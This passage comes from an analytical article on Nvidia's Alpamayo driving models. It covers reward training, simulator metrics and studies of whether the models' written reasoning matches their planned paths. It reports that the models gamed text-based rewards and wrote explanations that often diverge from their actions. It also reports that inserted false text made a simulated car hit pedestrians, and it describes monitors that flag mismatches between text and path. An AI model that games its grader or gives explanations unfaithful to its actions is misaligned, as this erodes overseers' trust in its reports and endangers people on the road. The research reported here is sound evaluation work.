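| First two stages only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + agreement reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the explanations much better but the paths slightly less accurate. Agreement between the explanations and the planned actions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so nearly half of the explanations did not match the planned action. The reward was based only on the text, and the model learned to write better explanations without planning actions that matched them.

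Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 without lowering the reasoning score. It also reduced the path error by 9 percent compared with the model before reinforcement learning. The lower path error is more convincing evidence of improvement than the reasoning and agreement scores, since neither reward directly measures distance from the human driver's path. The model was trained to raise the other two scores, and it can do that by learning what a particular grader scores highly.

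Most of the reduction in close encounters came from the safety reward, which cut the rate from 6.2 to 3.7 percent. The reasoning reward cut it from 6.9 to 5.8 percent, but the rate rose slightly when the researchers added the agreement reward. For a robotaxi, this suggests that penalizing dangerous paths directly improves safety more than rewarding good explanations does.

Even with all the rewards, about one explanation in six did not match the planned action. When the two did match, separate tests would still be needed to show whether the explanation influenced the path.

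### How much reasoning improved the paths

Nvidia's main published evidence that reasoning helps comes from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded drive. The measure is minADE6. The model plans six paths, the researchers calculate each one's average distance from the path the human driver took, and only the closest counts:

minADE6 = min over k = 1…6 of (1/T)·Σₜ ‖pₖ(t) − h(t)‖

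Here *pₖ(t)* is the car's position on the *k*th planned path at time *t*, *h(t)* is its recorded position, and *T* is the number of moments compared.

Taking the best of six paths is reasonable when a scene has several good plans, but a real car has to choose one without knowing which is best. In the reward experiment, the small model's most likely path was off by about 2 meters on average, while the best of six was off by less than 1 meter in a separate test on similar clips.

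The researchers compared three versions of the model. The first planned only a path, the second also named its maneuvers, and the third wrote out a decision and its causes. They further trained all three on the same labeled clips, and each version used two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. The results are given as minADE6, in meters, over six seconds.

| Test | Parameters | Path only | With maneuvers | With decision and causes |
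|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips, route unknown | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary clips, route unknown | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary clips, route known | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Hard clips, route known | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasoning helped most on the hard clips, where it reduced the error from 0.994 to 0.868 meters, the source of Nvidia's claim of a 12 percent improvement. On ordinary clips with a known route, the improvement was about 5 percent. The effect is probably real, because reasoning gave the best result in all four comparisons and it makes sense that an explanation helps more when the right action is less obvious.

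However, just naming the maneuver produced slightly more than half of the improvement on the hard clips, and giving causes produced the other 6 centimeters. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a maneuver before planning the path, without much reasoning about why. A model that named only the maneuver would need fewer tokens, a big advantage on a car's computer. On ordinary clips, though, naming maneuvers helped less, and it made the paths slightly worse for the small model without a route.

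Knowing the route helped more than reasoning did, reducing the small reasoning model's error on ordinary clips by 17 percent, from 0.955 to 0.794 meters. A robotaxi always has a route, so the tests with a known route are more relevant. In another test, a model with seven billion parameters had an 11 percent lower error than one with half a billion, about the same improvement as reasoning gave on the hard clips.

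The 12 percent figure applies to a much smaller model than the ones Nvidia has released. Nvidia repeats the figure for the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, but beside it is an internal note, evidently left in by accident, to "update the number when have 10B model". Reasoning could improve the released model's paths by more or less than 12 percent.

A lower minADE6 also doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. Suppose a human driver passes a cyclist with 1.5 meters to spare. A planned path that runs 1.2 meters closer to the cyclist the whole way leaves a gap of only 30 centimeters, yet it scores better than a path that follows the driver's exact line 1 meter per second slower, which may be perfectly safe. The first path has an average error of 1.2 meters. The second falls 6 meters behind over six seconds, so its average error is about 3 meters.

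The improvement on hard clips is therefore good evidence that written reasoning helps the model predict what a human driver will do, but weak evidence about crashes, which depend on rare, large mistakes that barely affect an average. To learn what happens after the car makes a small mistake, Nvidia needs closed-loop tests, where the model's actions change what it sees next.

### Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super

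Nvidia used reinforcement learning on both later models. *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (Nvidia, 2026) credits it with specific improvements in version 1.5, but Nvidia did not publish a comparison of 1.5 with and without reinforcement learning.

Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large as 1.5 and was trained on over 40 percent more hours of data, but its path accuracy is almost the same. On 1,434 hard clips, Nvidia measured a minADE6 over 6.4 seconds of 0.916 meters for 1.5 and 0.911 for 2 Super, an improvement of half a centimeter.

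The half-centimeter gain may be due to chance, and Nvidia gave no margin of error. If each model's error varies from clip to clip by about as much as its average, each score would be uncertain by roughly 2.4 centimeters. Testing both models on the same clips makes the comparison more precise than that, but probably not precise enough to detect a half-centimeter difference.

The choice of clips affects the error far more. On an earlier set of 937 hard clips, Nvidia measured an error of 1.11 meters for version 1.5, which is 19 centimeters worse than on the newer set. Nvidia lists Alpamayo 1 at 1.22 meters. If that figure comes from the older clips, version 1.5 reduced the error by about 9 percent rather than the apparent 25 percent.

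The larger model does better on some other tasks. On LingoQA, Wayve's set of questions about driving scenes, Nvidia reports a score of 79.2 for 2 Super, compared with 74.2 for 1.5 and 64.1 for Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the training data for 1.5 included material from LingoQA, which gave it an advantage over general-purpose models that had not been trained on that kind of question. The same may be true of 2 Super.

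Nvidia also intends 2 Super to label recordings. On 8,000 internal clips, its explanations scored 0.652 for similarity to those of human experts, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL, an open general-purpose model of about the same size. Nvidia gives the same two scores for a test of question answering, so one pair may be a copying error. The boxes 2 Super drew around the objects it mentioned also overlapped much better with the correct ones, at 0.71 compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL, where 1 is a perfect match. Good labels could improve a smaller model in a car even if 2 Super plans paths no better than 1.5.

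Alpamayo's score on a test of reasoning about unusual situations, such as roadworks and emergencies, rose slightly from 0.414 to 0.433. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. According to Nvidia's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), an AI grader called AlpaJudge scores each explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a hidden reference. A score of 0.433 therefore doesn't mean that 43 percent of the explanations were correct, and a sensible explanation could score badly if it differs from the reference.

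The test had only 284 events, and in October Nvidia removed 24 of them because another dataset contained human-written causes for the same clips. The scores for 2 Super and GPT-5.5 date from before that change. With so few events, a difference of 0.019 between the two Alpamayo models is weak evidence of progress.

GPT-5.5's lead of 0.069 over 2 Super is larger and harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 was better at identifying what mattered in an unusual scene, though it could not replace Alpamayo because it was not built to plan a car's path. Nvidia already uses general-purpose models to write training labels, and this result suggests it still has good reason to do so.

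## How the software is tested in reconstructed scenes

Nvidia runs closed-loop tests in a simulator to see how its driving models handle the results of their own actions. Most of the simulated streets are three-dimensional copies of places where someone has driven a car fitted with sensors.

### Three computers and a data factory

Nvidia divides the work among three kinds of computer, according to its September blog post: data-center systems that train the models, servers that run the simulations, and the computer in the car. Recorded drives go to the training systems, new models go from there to the simulation servers for testing, and a smaller version of a successful model goes into the car's computer. Jensen Huang also counted three computers for robots in general at GTC in March, according to Nvidia's transcript.

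Some accounts of GTC list four layers, but Nvidia does not appear to have used that count. The fourth is probably either Halos, Nvidia's safety system, or a design for preparing training data that Nvidia announced at GTC, and neither adds a fourth computer. Nvidia (2026) describes Halos as spanning all three computers, so a writer could easily count it as another layer. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* (2026) describes the three stages of the data design: one program selects useful recordings, a second creates variations of them, and a third checks the quality of the results.

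The data factory that Uber and Nvidia announced in October 2025 does a similar job. It uses Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models that generate and analyze video, according to Electronic Specifier's *NVIDIA & Uber make the world robotaxi-ready*. The work needs automation because a person watching 2,000 hours of video a year would take 1,500 years to finish the planned three million hours.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers sorted a smaller collection of recordings. Their software discards recordings with unreliable sensor data and thins out repetitive ones, such as straight highway driving. Engineers then search the remaining clips by written description, appearance or the path the car took to find construction zones, unusual weather and other situations that are rare in ordinary recordings.

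In September 2026, 11 months after the announcement, Nvidia wrote that the two companies were still building the data factory. Bolt, another ride-hailing company, also chose Nvidia's driving software in October, for use in Europe, and plans to start recording drives in Madrid in 2027, ifeng (凤凰网) reported.

### From a recorded drive to a new view

NuRec, Nvidia's reconstruction software, starts with a sensor log that contains video from several cameras and each camera's position and direction at every moment. The software fills a three-dimensional space with millions of blobs, each with its own position, size, shape, color and opacity. The method is called 3D Gaussian splatting because each blob fades from the center outward along a bell curve, or Gaussian.

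At first the blobs look nothing like a street. The software draws the scene from the viewpoint of one of the recording cameras, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this for many images until the blobs closely reproduce the recording. Blobs that belong to a moving car travel along that car's recorded path.

To draw one pixel, the software blends all the blobs along the line of sight, from front to back:

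C = Σᵢ cᵢ·αᵢ·Πⱼ₌₁…ᵢ₋₁ (1 − αⱼ)

Here *C* is the color of the pixel, *cᵢ* is the color of the *i*th blob from the front, and *αᵢ* is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose the front blob is red with an opacity of 0.6, and a white blob behind it has an opacity of 0.9. The red blob supplies 60 percent of the color, the white blob supplies 90 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 36 percent, and whatever is farther back supplies the last 4 percent. The formula is smooth, so the software can calculate how a small change to any blob would affect the picture.

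The blobs have positions in space, so the software can also draw the scene from places where no camera has been. If the simulated car drifts half a meter to the left of the recorded path, a nearby parked car shifts more in the picture than a distant building does, as it would on a real street.

### How AlpaSim runs a test

AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator, uses these pictures to run the driving model in a loop. It places virtual cameras at the simulated car's current position and sends the images to the driving model, which plans a path. A controller then calculates how to follow that path, and a simplified physical model calculates the car's new position. The loop typically repeats ten times per simulated second.

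According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim uses a separate map and a model of the ground surface to check for collisions and for driving off the road. The pictures alone would be a poor basis for scoring because the reconstructed scene is a cloud of soft blobs with no exact edges.

Unlike real traffic, a simulator can also pause while a slow model computes. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that speeding up the driving model cut the time for each step in AlpaSim from 1,150 milliseconds to 463. Engineers can add artificial delays to AlpaSim, according to Nvidia, but without them a model far too slow for a car can still score well. This matters for Alpamayo 2 Super, which would need about two seconds on a Thor chip just to write its reasoning.

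### Where the reconstruction fails

The first weakness is that a log contains only what the cameras saw. If the simulated car changes lanes, the simulator may need to show the far side of a truck, which no camera recorded. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists blur, ghost images, missing areas and shapes floating in the air as typical results. NuRec's images quickly become less realistic as the car gets farther from the recorded path. *AETHER* (2026), a paper on a rival simulator, attributes such faults to the conflict between reconstruction, which relies on the log, and closed-loop testing, which keeps taking the car into situations the log never covered.

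Nvidia ignores any event that happens when the car is more than 4 meters from the recorded path, slightly more than the width of a lane. This rule keeps a model from losing points because of a poorly reconstructed image, but it also excludes some real failures, such as a crash after a wrong turn. The rule could matter quite often, since the original model's greatest distance from the recorded path averaged 20 meters in the *FlashDrive* test of 100 random scenes, although a few wrong turns could account for much of that average.

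The second weakness is that other road users normally replay their recorded movements. If the human driver went through a yellow light and the car behind followed, that car will hit the model's car from behind in the simulation if the model stops at the light. A real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make a scene too easy, because a pedestrian who stepped back to let the human driver pass will step back again whatever the model does.

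Nvidia's researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 through 574 reconstructed scenes and compared it with a smaller experimental model, which was built from the OmniDreams video generator and produces no written reasoning. Most of the collisions in these tests were rear-end collisions.

| Collision | Alpamayo 1.5 (10 billion parameters) | OmniDreams driving model (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| From behind | 5.3% | 3.0% |
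| At the front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| At the side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Total | 6.9% | 4.2% |

The smaller model's collision rate is 2.7 percentage points lower, but 2.3 of those points are collisions from behind. It may have fewer of these because it keeps closer to the recorded driver's speed, which makes it less likely to be hit by cars that can't brake. In front collisions, which are more likely to be the model's fault, the difference is about one scene in 574. Still, the smaller model did at least as well with a fifth of the parameters and no written reasoning, which slightly weakens the case that a robotaxi needs such reasoning.

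Nvidia has since released a traffic model that lets simulated road users react to the car, but replay remains common. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry in Nvidia's public AlpaSim competition, notes that other road users in the competition's simulations repeat their recorded movements.

### What the AlpaSim score measures

The AlpaSim score is the average distance a model drives between events:

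AlpaSim score = kilometers driven ÷ number of events

Each simulation ends at the first event, which is either leaving the drivable area or a close encounter with another road user. Higher scores are better.

In *Alpamayo-R1*, Nvidia's researchers tested two models in 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen for their high level of interaction between road users. Neither model was given its route. One planned only a path, and the other also wrote out its reasoning.

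| Measure | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an off-road event | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| AlpaSim score (km) | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score, at fault (km) | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The drop in off-road events is fairly good evidence that reasoning helps, since the two ranges don't overlap. The car left the road in about eight of the 75 scenes instead of 13.

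The reported 25 percent reduction in close encounters is a change from about three scenes to about two. The margins of error are far larger than that difference, so the test can't show whether reasoning prevents close encounters.

The at-fault score, which excludes close encounters from behind, barely changed. The published definition doesn't make clear whether off-road events count toward it. If they do, it is odd that a one-third drop in them barely affected the score. If they don't, reasoning did not measurably reduce the close encounters the car caused.

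Nvidia tested Alpamayo 2 Super on a larger set of 913 scenes. The model scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for version 1.5. If those margins are standard errors, the difference of 0.13 has an uncertainty of √(0.13² + 0.10²), or about 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. Nvidia's example settings for the test also give 2 Super only four of the seven cameras it can use, so the score may not reflect the benefit of camera coverage in all directions.

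Scores from different tests are hard to compare. The researchers picked the 75 scenes for their difficulty, so the rise from 0.50 to 1.50 does not mean the newer model drives three times as well. On another page, Nvidia gives a score of 0.81 for an unspecified Alpamayo model on 910 scenes, which are probably almost the same as the 913. An older model, different settings or a change in the scoring could explain the lower figure.

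The scoring software has also had faults. According to Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), an early version of the public competition recorded violations in some scenes even when the car followed the human driver's exact path. On October 22, the organizers corrected a second fault that had produced false failures, and rescored the official entries. Finding such errors is a good reason to run a public competition, but they are also a reason not to read much into small differences in scores.

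### Why the score is not an accident rate

A score of 1.50 would be terrible if it described ordinary driving. A ten-kilometer trip would include six or seven events. The real rate for a robotaxi should be far lower, for several reasons:

- A close encounter is not necessarily a crash.
- Nvidia describes the benchmark as a test of unusual situations, which are much rarer on an ordinary trip.
- Cars that replay their movements cause collisions that real drivers would avoid.
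- The tests cover an open research model that uses only cameras, without the radar, lidar and separate safety software planned for the Uber cars.

Other features of the test make the model look better than it would on a road. The 4-meter rule removes some failures. A 20-second scene is too short to show a mistake that develops over several minutes, such as getting trapped in a blocked street. The scenes also come from drives that a human completed, so there was always at least one safe way through.

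The sample is also very small for judging road safety. If each of the 913 scenes lasts 20 seconds, the set contains about five hours of driving. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is roughly 150 kilometers, and a score of 1.50 would mean about 100 events, or one in every nine scenes. This is enough to find common weaknesses, but it provides almost no information about serious crashes. Human drivers have those so rarely that five hours of good driving would be no evidence of safety.

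The AlpaSim score is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same scenes. Even then, the difference in scores has to be larger than the difference between Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super.

### Training inside the simulator

AlpaGym, Nvidia's reinforcement learning system, uses AlpaSim to train models as well as test them. It scores the consequences of a series of decisions, whereas Alpamayo 1's rewards were based on one planned path at a time.

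This should help with a known weakness of imitation. Good human drivers rarely drift toward the curb, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A model that makes a small steering error can end up in a position that is rare in its training data, make a larger error there, and drift farther. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports this pattern in reconstructed scenes, where the prediction errors of a driving model called UniAD grew much larger once the model controlled the car. Planning more often did not reliably fix the problem.

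A model trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's faults. If the simulated car behind never brakes, for example, the model can improve its score by braking less, which is dangerous on a real street. The reactive traffic model that Nvidia released alongside AlpaGym should reduce this risk but can't eliminate it, since simulated drivers may still be more or less forgiving than real ones.

The computing required can be modest, at least for a small model. *Lao Siji* adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using drives collected in AlpaSim. Collecting the drives and training the model took about 36 hours of work for a single graphics processor.

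### Generated scenes

OmniDreams replaces the reconstruction with an AI video generator. It starts from one real image, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a simple diagram of the lanes and road users. It generates what the cameras would see as the car moves, using its earlier frames to keep the scene consistent. Engineers can change a sunny street to a snowy one by editing the text, or add an animal to the first image and have the generator animate it.

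Nvidia's researchers trained OmniDreams on about 21,000 hours of driving. Its images stay realistic much farther from the recorded path than NuRec's do, and it is better at showing how pedestrians move. But if the car turns a corner that no camera recorded, OmniDreams will invent a plausible street, while NuRec will produce a visibly broken picture.

The four-camera version of OmniDreams produces 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 7 meters in that time, and the model can't respond to anything new until the next batch. That makes OmniDreams a poor test of emergency braking for now. Image quality also declines during a scene. A standard measure of how much generated video differs from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five.

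To check whether generated scenes give useful results, the researchers ran four driving models through 501 scenes in both NuRec and OmniDreams. The models ranked in the same order by total incidents in both simulators, which the researchers call direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world.

That conclusion is too strong. OmniDreams was compared with NuRec, not with cars on a road, and both simulators used the same software for traffic and physics, so they could share the same errors. Three of the four models tested were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 using four, two or one of its cameras, and almost any reasonable test should rank those in that order. The result does suggest that OmniDreams can detect large differences between models.

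### Do the results carry over to real roads?

There is decent evidence that the reconstructed images are good enough near the recorded path. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation* tested three driving models on real images and on images from scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. The models predicted paths about equally well from both. The comparison was open-loop, so it didn't test views far from the recording or the behavior of other drivers.

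AlpaSim also compares well with other common tests. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that in the first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, the model plans only once and gets no feedback. Bench2Drive has reactive traffic, but its images come from a game engine. AlpaSim with the new traffic model could combine realistic images with reactive traffic.

There is much less evidence about actual driving. Nvidia claims that adding AlpaSim results to an evaluation reduces the variance of important real-world measurements by up to 83 percent. Variance is normally inversely proportional to the amount of data, so the best case would be equivalent to having about six times as many road miles. If Nvidia used the standard statistical method for this, the simulated and real results must have a correlation of about 0.9 on that measurement. That would be impressive,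 but "up to" means the other measurements improved less, and a strong correlation doesn't mean the simulated rate equals the real one.

Nobody outside Nvidia appears to have published a comparison of a model's AlpaSim results with its record on real roads. In October, Nvidia announced Halos SAFE, a framework that connects simulation with tests on the car's computer, road tests and fleet monitoring, according to 凤凰网. Those connections would make such a comparison easier.

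The operator phase in Los Angeles would be a good opportunity to check the simulation against real driving. Nvidia could run the exact software from the Uber cars through reconstructed Los Angeles streets and publish predictions of where and how often operators will have to take over before the cars start carrying passengers.

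## Whether the car does what its stated reasoning says

Nvidia claims that the short reasoning text Alpamayo writes before it plans a path helps the model drive in rare situations and lets people inspect the car's decisions. Simulator scores test only the first claim, since a car can drive well while its explanations are wrong.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves a model's decisions and "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached them. Marco Pavone, a co-author, also works at Nvidia and co-wrote the *Alpamayo-R1* paper.

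Alpamayo's reasoning could be functional without being faithful, because the action expert can plan a path from the images without relying on the text. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Nvidia researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that text from driving models can look like reasoning even when a separate part of the model produced the action.

### Stated and planned actions in rare scenarios

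*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 unusual driving scenarios. The researchers spent two years recording the scenarios, mostly around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest in Germany. They looked for construction zones, accidents, closed roads, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They set aside 400 of the scenarios for testing.

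In each test, a model writes its reasoning and plans a path for the next five seconds. A small language model picks the driving actions from a fixed list that most closely match the text, and other software identifies the actions in the planned path. The researchers then compare the two sets of actions. They check steering and speed separately, for the first three seconds and the last two, so each scenario has four comparisons.

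The path also gets a score from 0 to 10. A path like the human expert's gets 10, the right maneuver at the wrong speed gets 7, a safe path that ignores the route instruction gets 4, and a crash gets 0. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Path score | All stated actions match | Average match | Path score if the stated actions are followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 56% | 4.69 |
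| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 61% | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (Google) | 4.40 | 44% | 77% | 4.55 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 77% | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (Nvidia) | 3.65 | 50% | 67% | 4.01 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 59% | 3.90 |

Alpamayo 2, probably the Super version, planned the best paths of the ten models, but its path matched all its stated actions in only 14 percent of scenarios. Cosmos-Reason2, a general model for robots from the same family as Alpamayo's backbone, planned worse paths, but they matched its text much more often.

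The 14 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a scenario fails if even one of the four stated actions doesn't match the path. On average, 56 percent of Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path. If each action independently had a 56 percent chance of matching, all four would match in about 10 percent of scenarios.

The scoring may also penalize Alpamayo for its short explanations. The researchers asked the general-purpose models to explain their steering and speed, but let Alpamayo write its usual short sentence. A sentence like "Nudge left to pass the parked truck" doesn't mention speed or what the car will do four seconds later. The software always picks the closest action on its list, so some mismatches may involve actions that Alpamayo never stated. When the researchers also accepted the second-closest action, Alpamayo 2's average rose by 11 percentage points,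 to 67 percent. The general-purpose models gained five points or less.

Even at 67 percent, a third of the actions attributed to the text don't appear in the path, so a passenger who read that the car was about to slow down could not count on it doing so.

### Which was better, the text or the path

A mismatch can mean that the model wrote something sensible and then planned a bad path, or the reverse. To find out which, Wagner and colleagues converted the stated actions into a path using a simple physical model of a car. They scored that path the same way as the one the model had planned.

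For eight of the ten models, following the text gave a better average score. When AutoVLA's two paths scored differently, the one based on its text was better 86 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that most of these models choose sensible actions but are bad at turning them into paths.

Alpamayo was the exception. The plan in the text was better only 46 percent of the time for version 1.5 and 38 percent for Alpamayo 2, and following it lowered both models' average scores by almost 0.4 points. This is probably because Alpamayo has a dedicated action expert, trained on a huge amount of human driving, that can use image details that a single sentence leaves out. Wagner and colleagues describe Alpamayo as a good path planner that ignores a worse written plan.

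The simple physical model can produce a good path when it is given good actions. When the researchers gave it the human expert's actions, it scored 5.93, well above Alpamayo 2's own 5.06. Better stated actions could therefore have beaten Alpamayo's paths, so the text was the weaker part. A version of Alpamayo that always obeyed its text would be easier to understand but would probably drive worse.

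### Driving without the text

The same researchers then hid the written reasoning from Alpamayo's action expert, which should make its paths worse if the model needs that reasoning to drive. Instead, the average score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for version 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. These changes are close to the normal variation between runs, so the reasoning made no clear difference.

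In another test, researchers made the models choose words more and more randomly until the reasoning became nonsense. The match between text and path fell sharply, but the path scores fell much less. Both tests suggest that the action expert gets most of what it needs from the images and the car's recent motion.

This seems to conflict with Nvidia's finding that reasoning reduced the path error on hard clips by 12 percent, but both results can be right if the benefit comes mainly from training. Nvidia compared models with different training, while Wagner and colleagues took models that were already trained and hid their reasoning text. A model trained to predict why a driver braked may learn to notice cyclists, and it can still notice them when the explanation is hidden.

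Tang and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training, and that a model can later replace it with something faster. Foutter and colleagues found related evidence when they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The later model often planned better paths even where its written reasoning had not improved or had become worse.

There is also weak evidence that reasoning models handle rare scenarios better. Alpamayo 2 scored far above the 3.29 of UniAD, a driving model without written reasoning. But the two models differ in size, age and training data, and AutoVLA scored below UniAD despite its reasoning.

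If the benefit comes from training, a robotaxi could skip generating the text in most situations and plan faster, but it would then leave no explanation to inspect. The tests can't rule out that the text matters in a few dangerous moments, because an effect that rare would barely change an average over 400 scenarios. The tests were also open-loop, meaning the model's planned path didn't change what it saw next, so they missed any effect that builds up as the car moves.

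### Changing what the text says

Hiding the text shows whether the model needs it. Replacing it with a false statement shows whether the text can change the path.

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested this on 349 recorded events from Nvidia's dataset (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). They kept the images the same, edited the model's text and measured how far the planned path moved. Even a paraphrase with the same meaning can move the path a little, so they subtracted that effect. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the path by an average of about 3.3 meters.

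The table gives the average movement in meters and as a percentage of the movement from blanking the cameras.

| Edit | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.22 m (7%) | 0.01 m (under 1%) |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.03 m (1%) | 0.10 m (3%) |
| Use the decision from another scene | 0.07 m (2%) | 0.48 m (14%) |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.10 m (3%) | 0.60 m (18%) |
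| Have an AI model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong | 0.48 m (15%) | 0.64 m (19%) |

Alpamayo 1 responded clearly to only one of the three false decisions, while version 1.5 responded to all three. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which Nvidia used on version 1.5 but not on the released Alpamayo 1. Nvidia's agreement reward therefore seems to have worked to some extent.

The effect is still small compared with the change the false text describes. When the researchers negated version 1.5's decision, the end of its path moved by about 2 meters on average. A car that continues at 36 km/h covers 64 meters in 6.4 seconds, while one that brakes gently to a stop covers about 25, so a model that fully followed a switch between stopping and continuing would move the end of its path by tens of meters. Some edits called for smaller changes, but an average of 2 meters suggests that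 the model usually followed the images rather than the text.

Researchers at AV Labs, the Uber division that collects driving data, found a stronger effect. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted false text into Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. On an empty road, a false statement about a car ahead shortened the planned path by only 0.39 meters at two seconds. When the researchers repeated the statement in every new plan, the car had traveled 20 meters less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Small changes to each plan can therefore add up if the model repeats a mistake.

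They also put obstacles on the simulated road and told the model that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. The model seems to have followed the false text only when the obstacle was small in the image.

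Nguyen and colleagues call their measured effects upper bounds. Alpamayo was trained on real video, so it probably processes images of an artificial world less accurately and relies more on the text. The KAIST results come from the kind of images Alpamayo was built for, so they are a better guide to the size of the effect. The effect has the same direction in both studies, and in both it is weaker in Alpamayo 1.

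In a third test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations, and its path did not change. The test covered only one scene, so it is weak evidence compared with 349 events.

Together, these studies suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 drives about as well with its own text as with none, but can drive worse with false text. This complicates the text's use as a safety feature, because a stronger link between text and path would make the explanations more informative but also make mistakes in them more harmful.

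### How often the text is right

If false text can affect the path, it matters how often Alpamayo writes something false. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim to build DriveAlignBench, a dataset of 150 pairs of text and path. People checked whether each text described the scene correctly, proposed a safe maneuver and made sense.

Fifty of the texts, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 included a claim about the scene that the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane, and the other seven proposed something unsafe. The text was usually right about following a car (40 of 52) or keeping to a lane (61 of 75), but about only 16 of 42 lane changes.

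For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the planned path did not carry out the stated maneuver. That left 74 of the original 150 pairs, or about half, with a text that was both right about the scene and consistent with the path. The researchers chose the pairs for variety, so the share would probably be higher in ordinary driving. One person did most of the labeling.

The KAIST team got a more encouraging result when it erased from the images an object that Alpamayo's text had given as the reason for a maneuver, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. In more than 150 such cases for each Alpamayo version, the new text consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one case, version 1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same. The team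 judged these cases by eye and did not measure how far the paths moved.

Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded properly in its text in 17 percent of cases and in its path in 15 percent. It did both in under 5 percent, or about three scenes. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. Artificial hazards may look odd to a model trained on real video, so these rates are weak evidence of how it would respond in real emergencies.

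*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models understand which objects affect the car. For example, a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk may not affect the car, but would after stepping into the road. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 percent of the test's 7,285 questions correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for Cosmos-Reason2 and an expected 45.8 percent for random guessing.

Something besides a lack of knowledge usually contributes to a score below chance. Chembu and colleagues marked as wrong any answer their software couldn't read, and they gave the models images half a second apart, a much longer gap than Alpamayo normally gets. The result is decent evidence that driving training weakened the model's ability to answer questions, but poor evidence about how the model chooses a path.

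### A monitor that compares the text with the path

A mismatch between text and path could still be a useful warning. Among the 100 reliable texts in DriveAlignBench, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. Yu and colleagues therefore built monitors that compare the text with the path and raise an alarm if the two don't match.

One version gives a language model the text and the path's coordinates. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. Many of these false alarms came from curved roads. In one example, the text described a nudge to the left. The car did move left within its lane, but its path ended 6.6 meters to the right because the road curved that way.

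When the researchers added the position of the lane, the same judge caught 21 of the 26 mismatches with only 4 false alarms.

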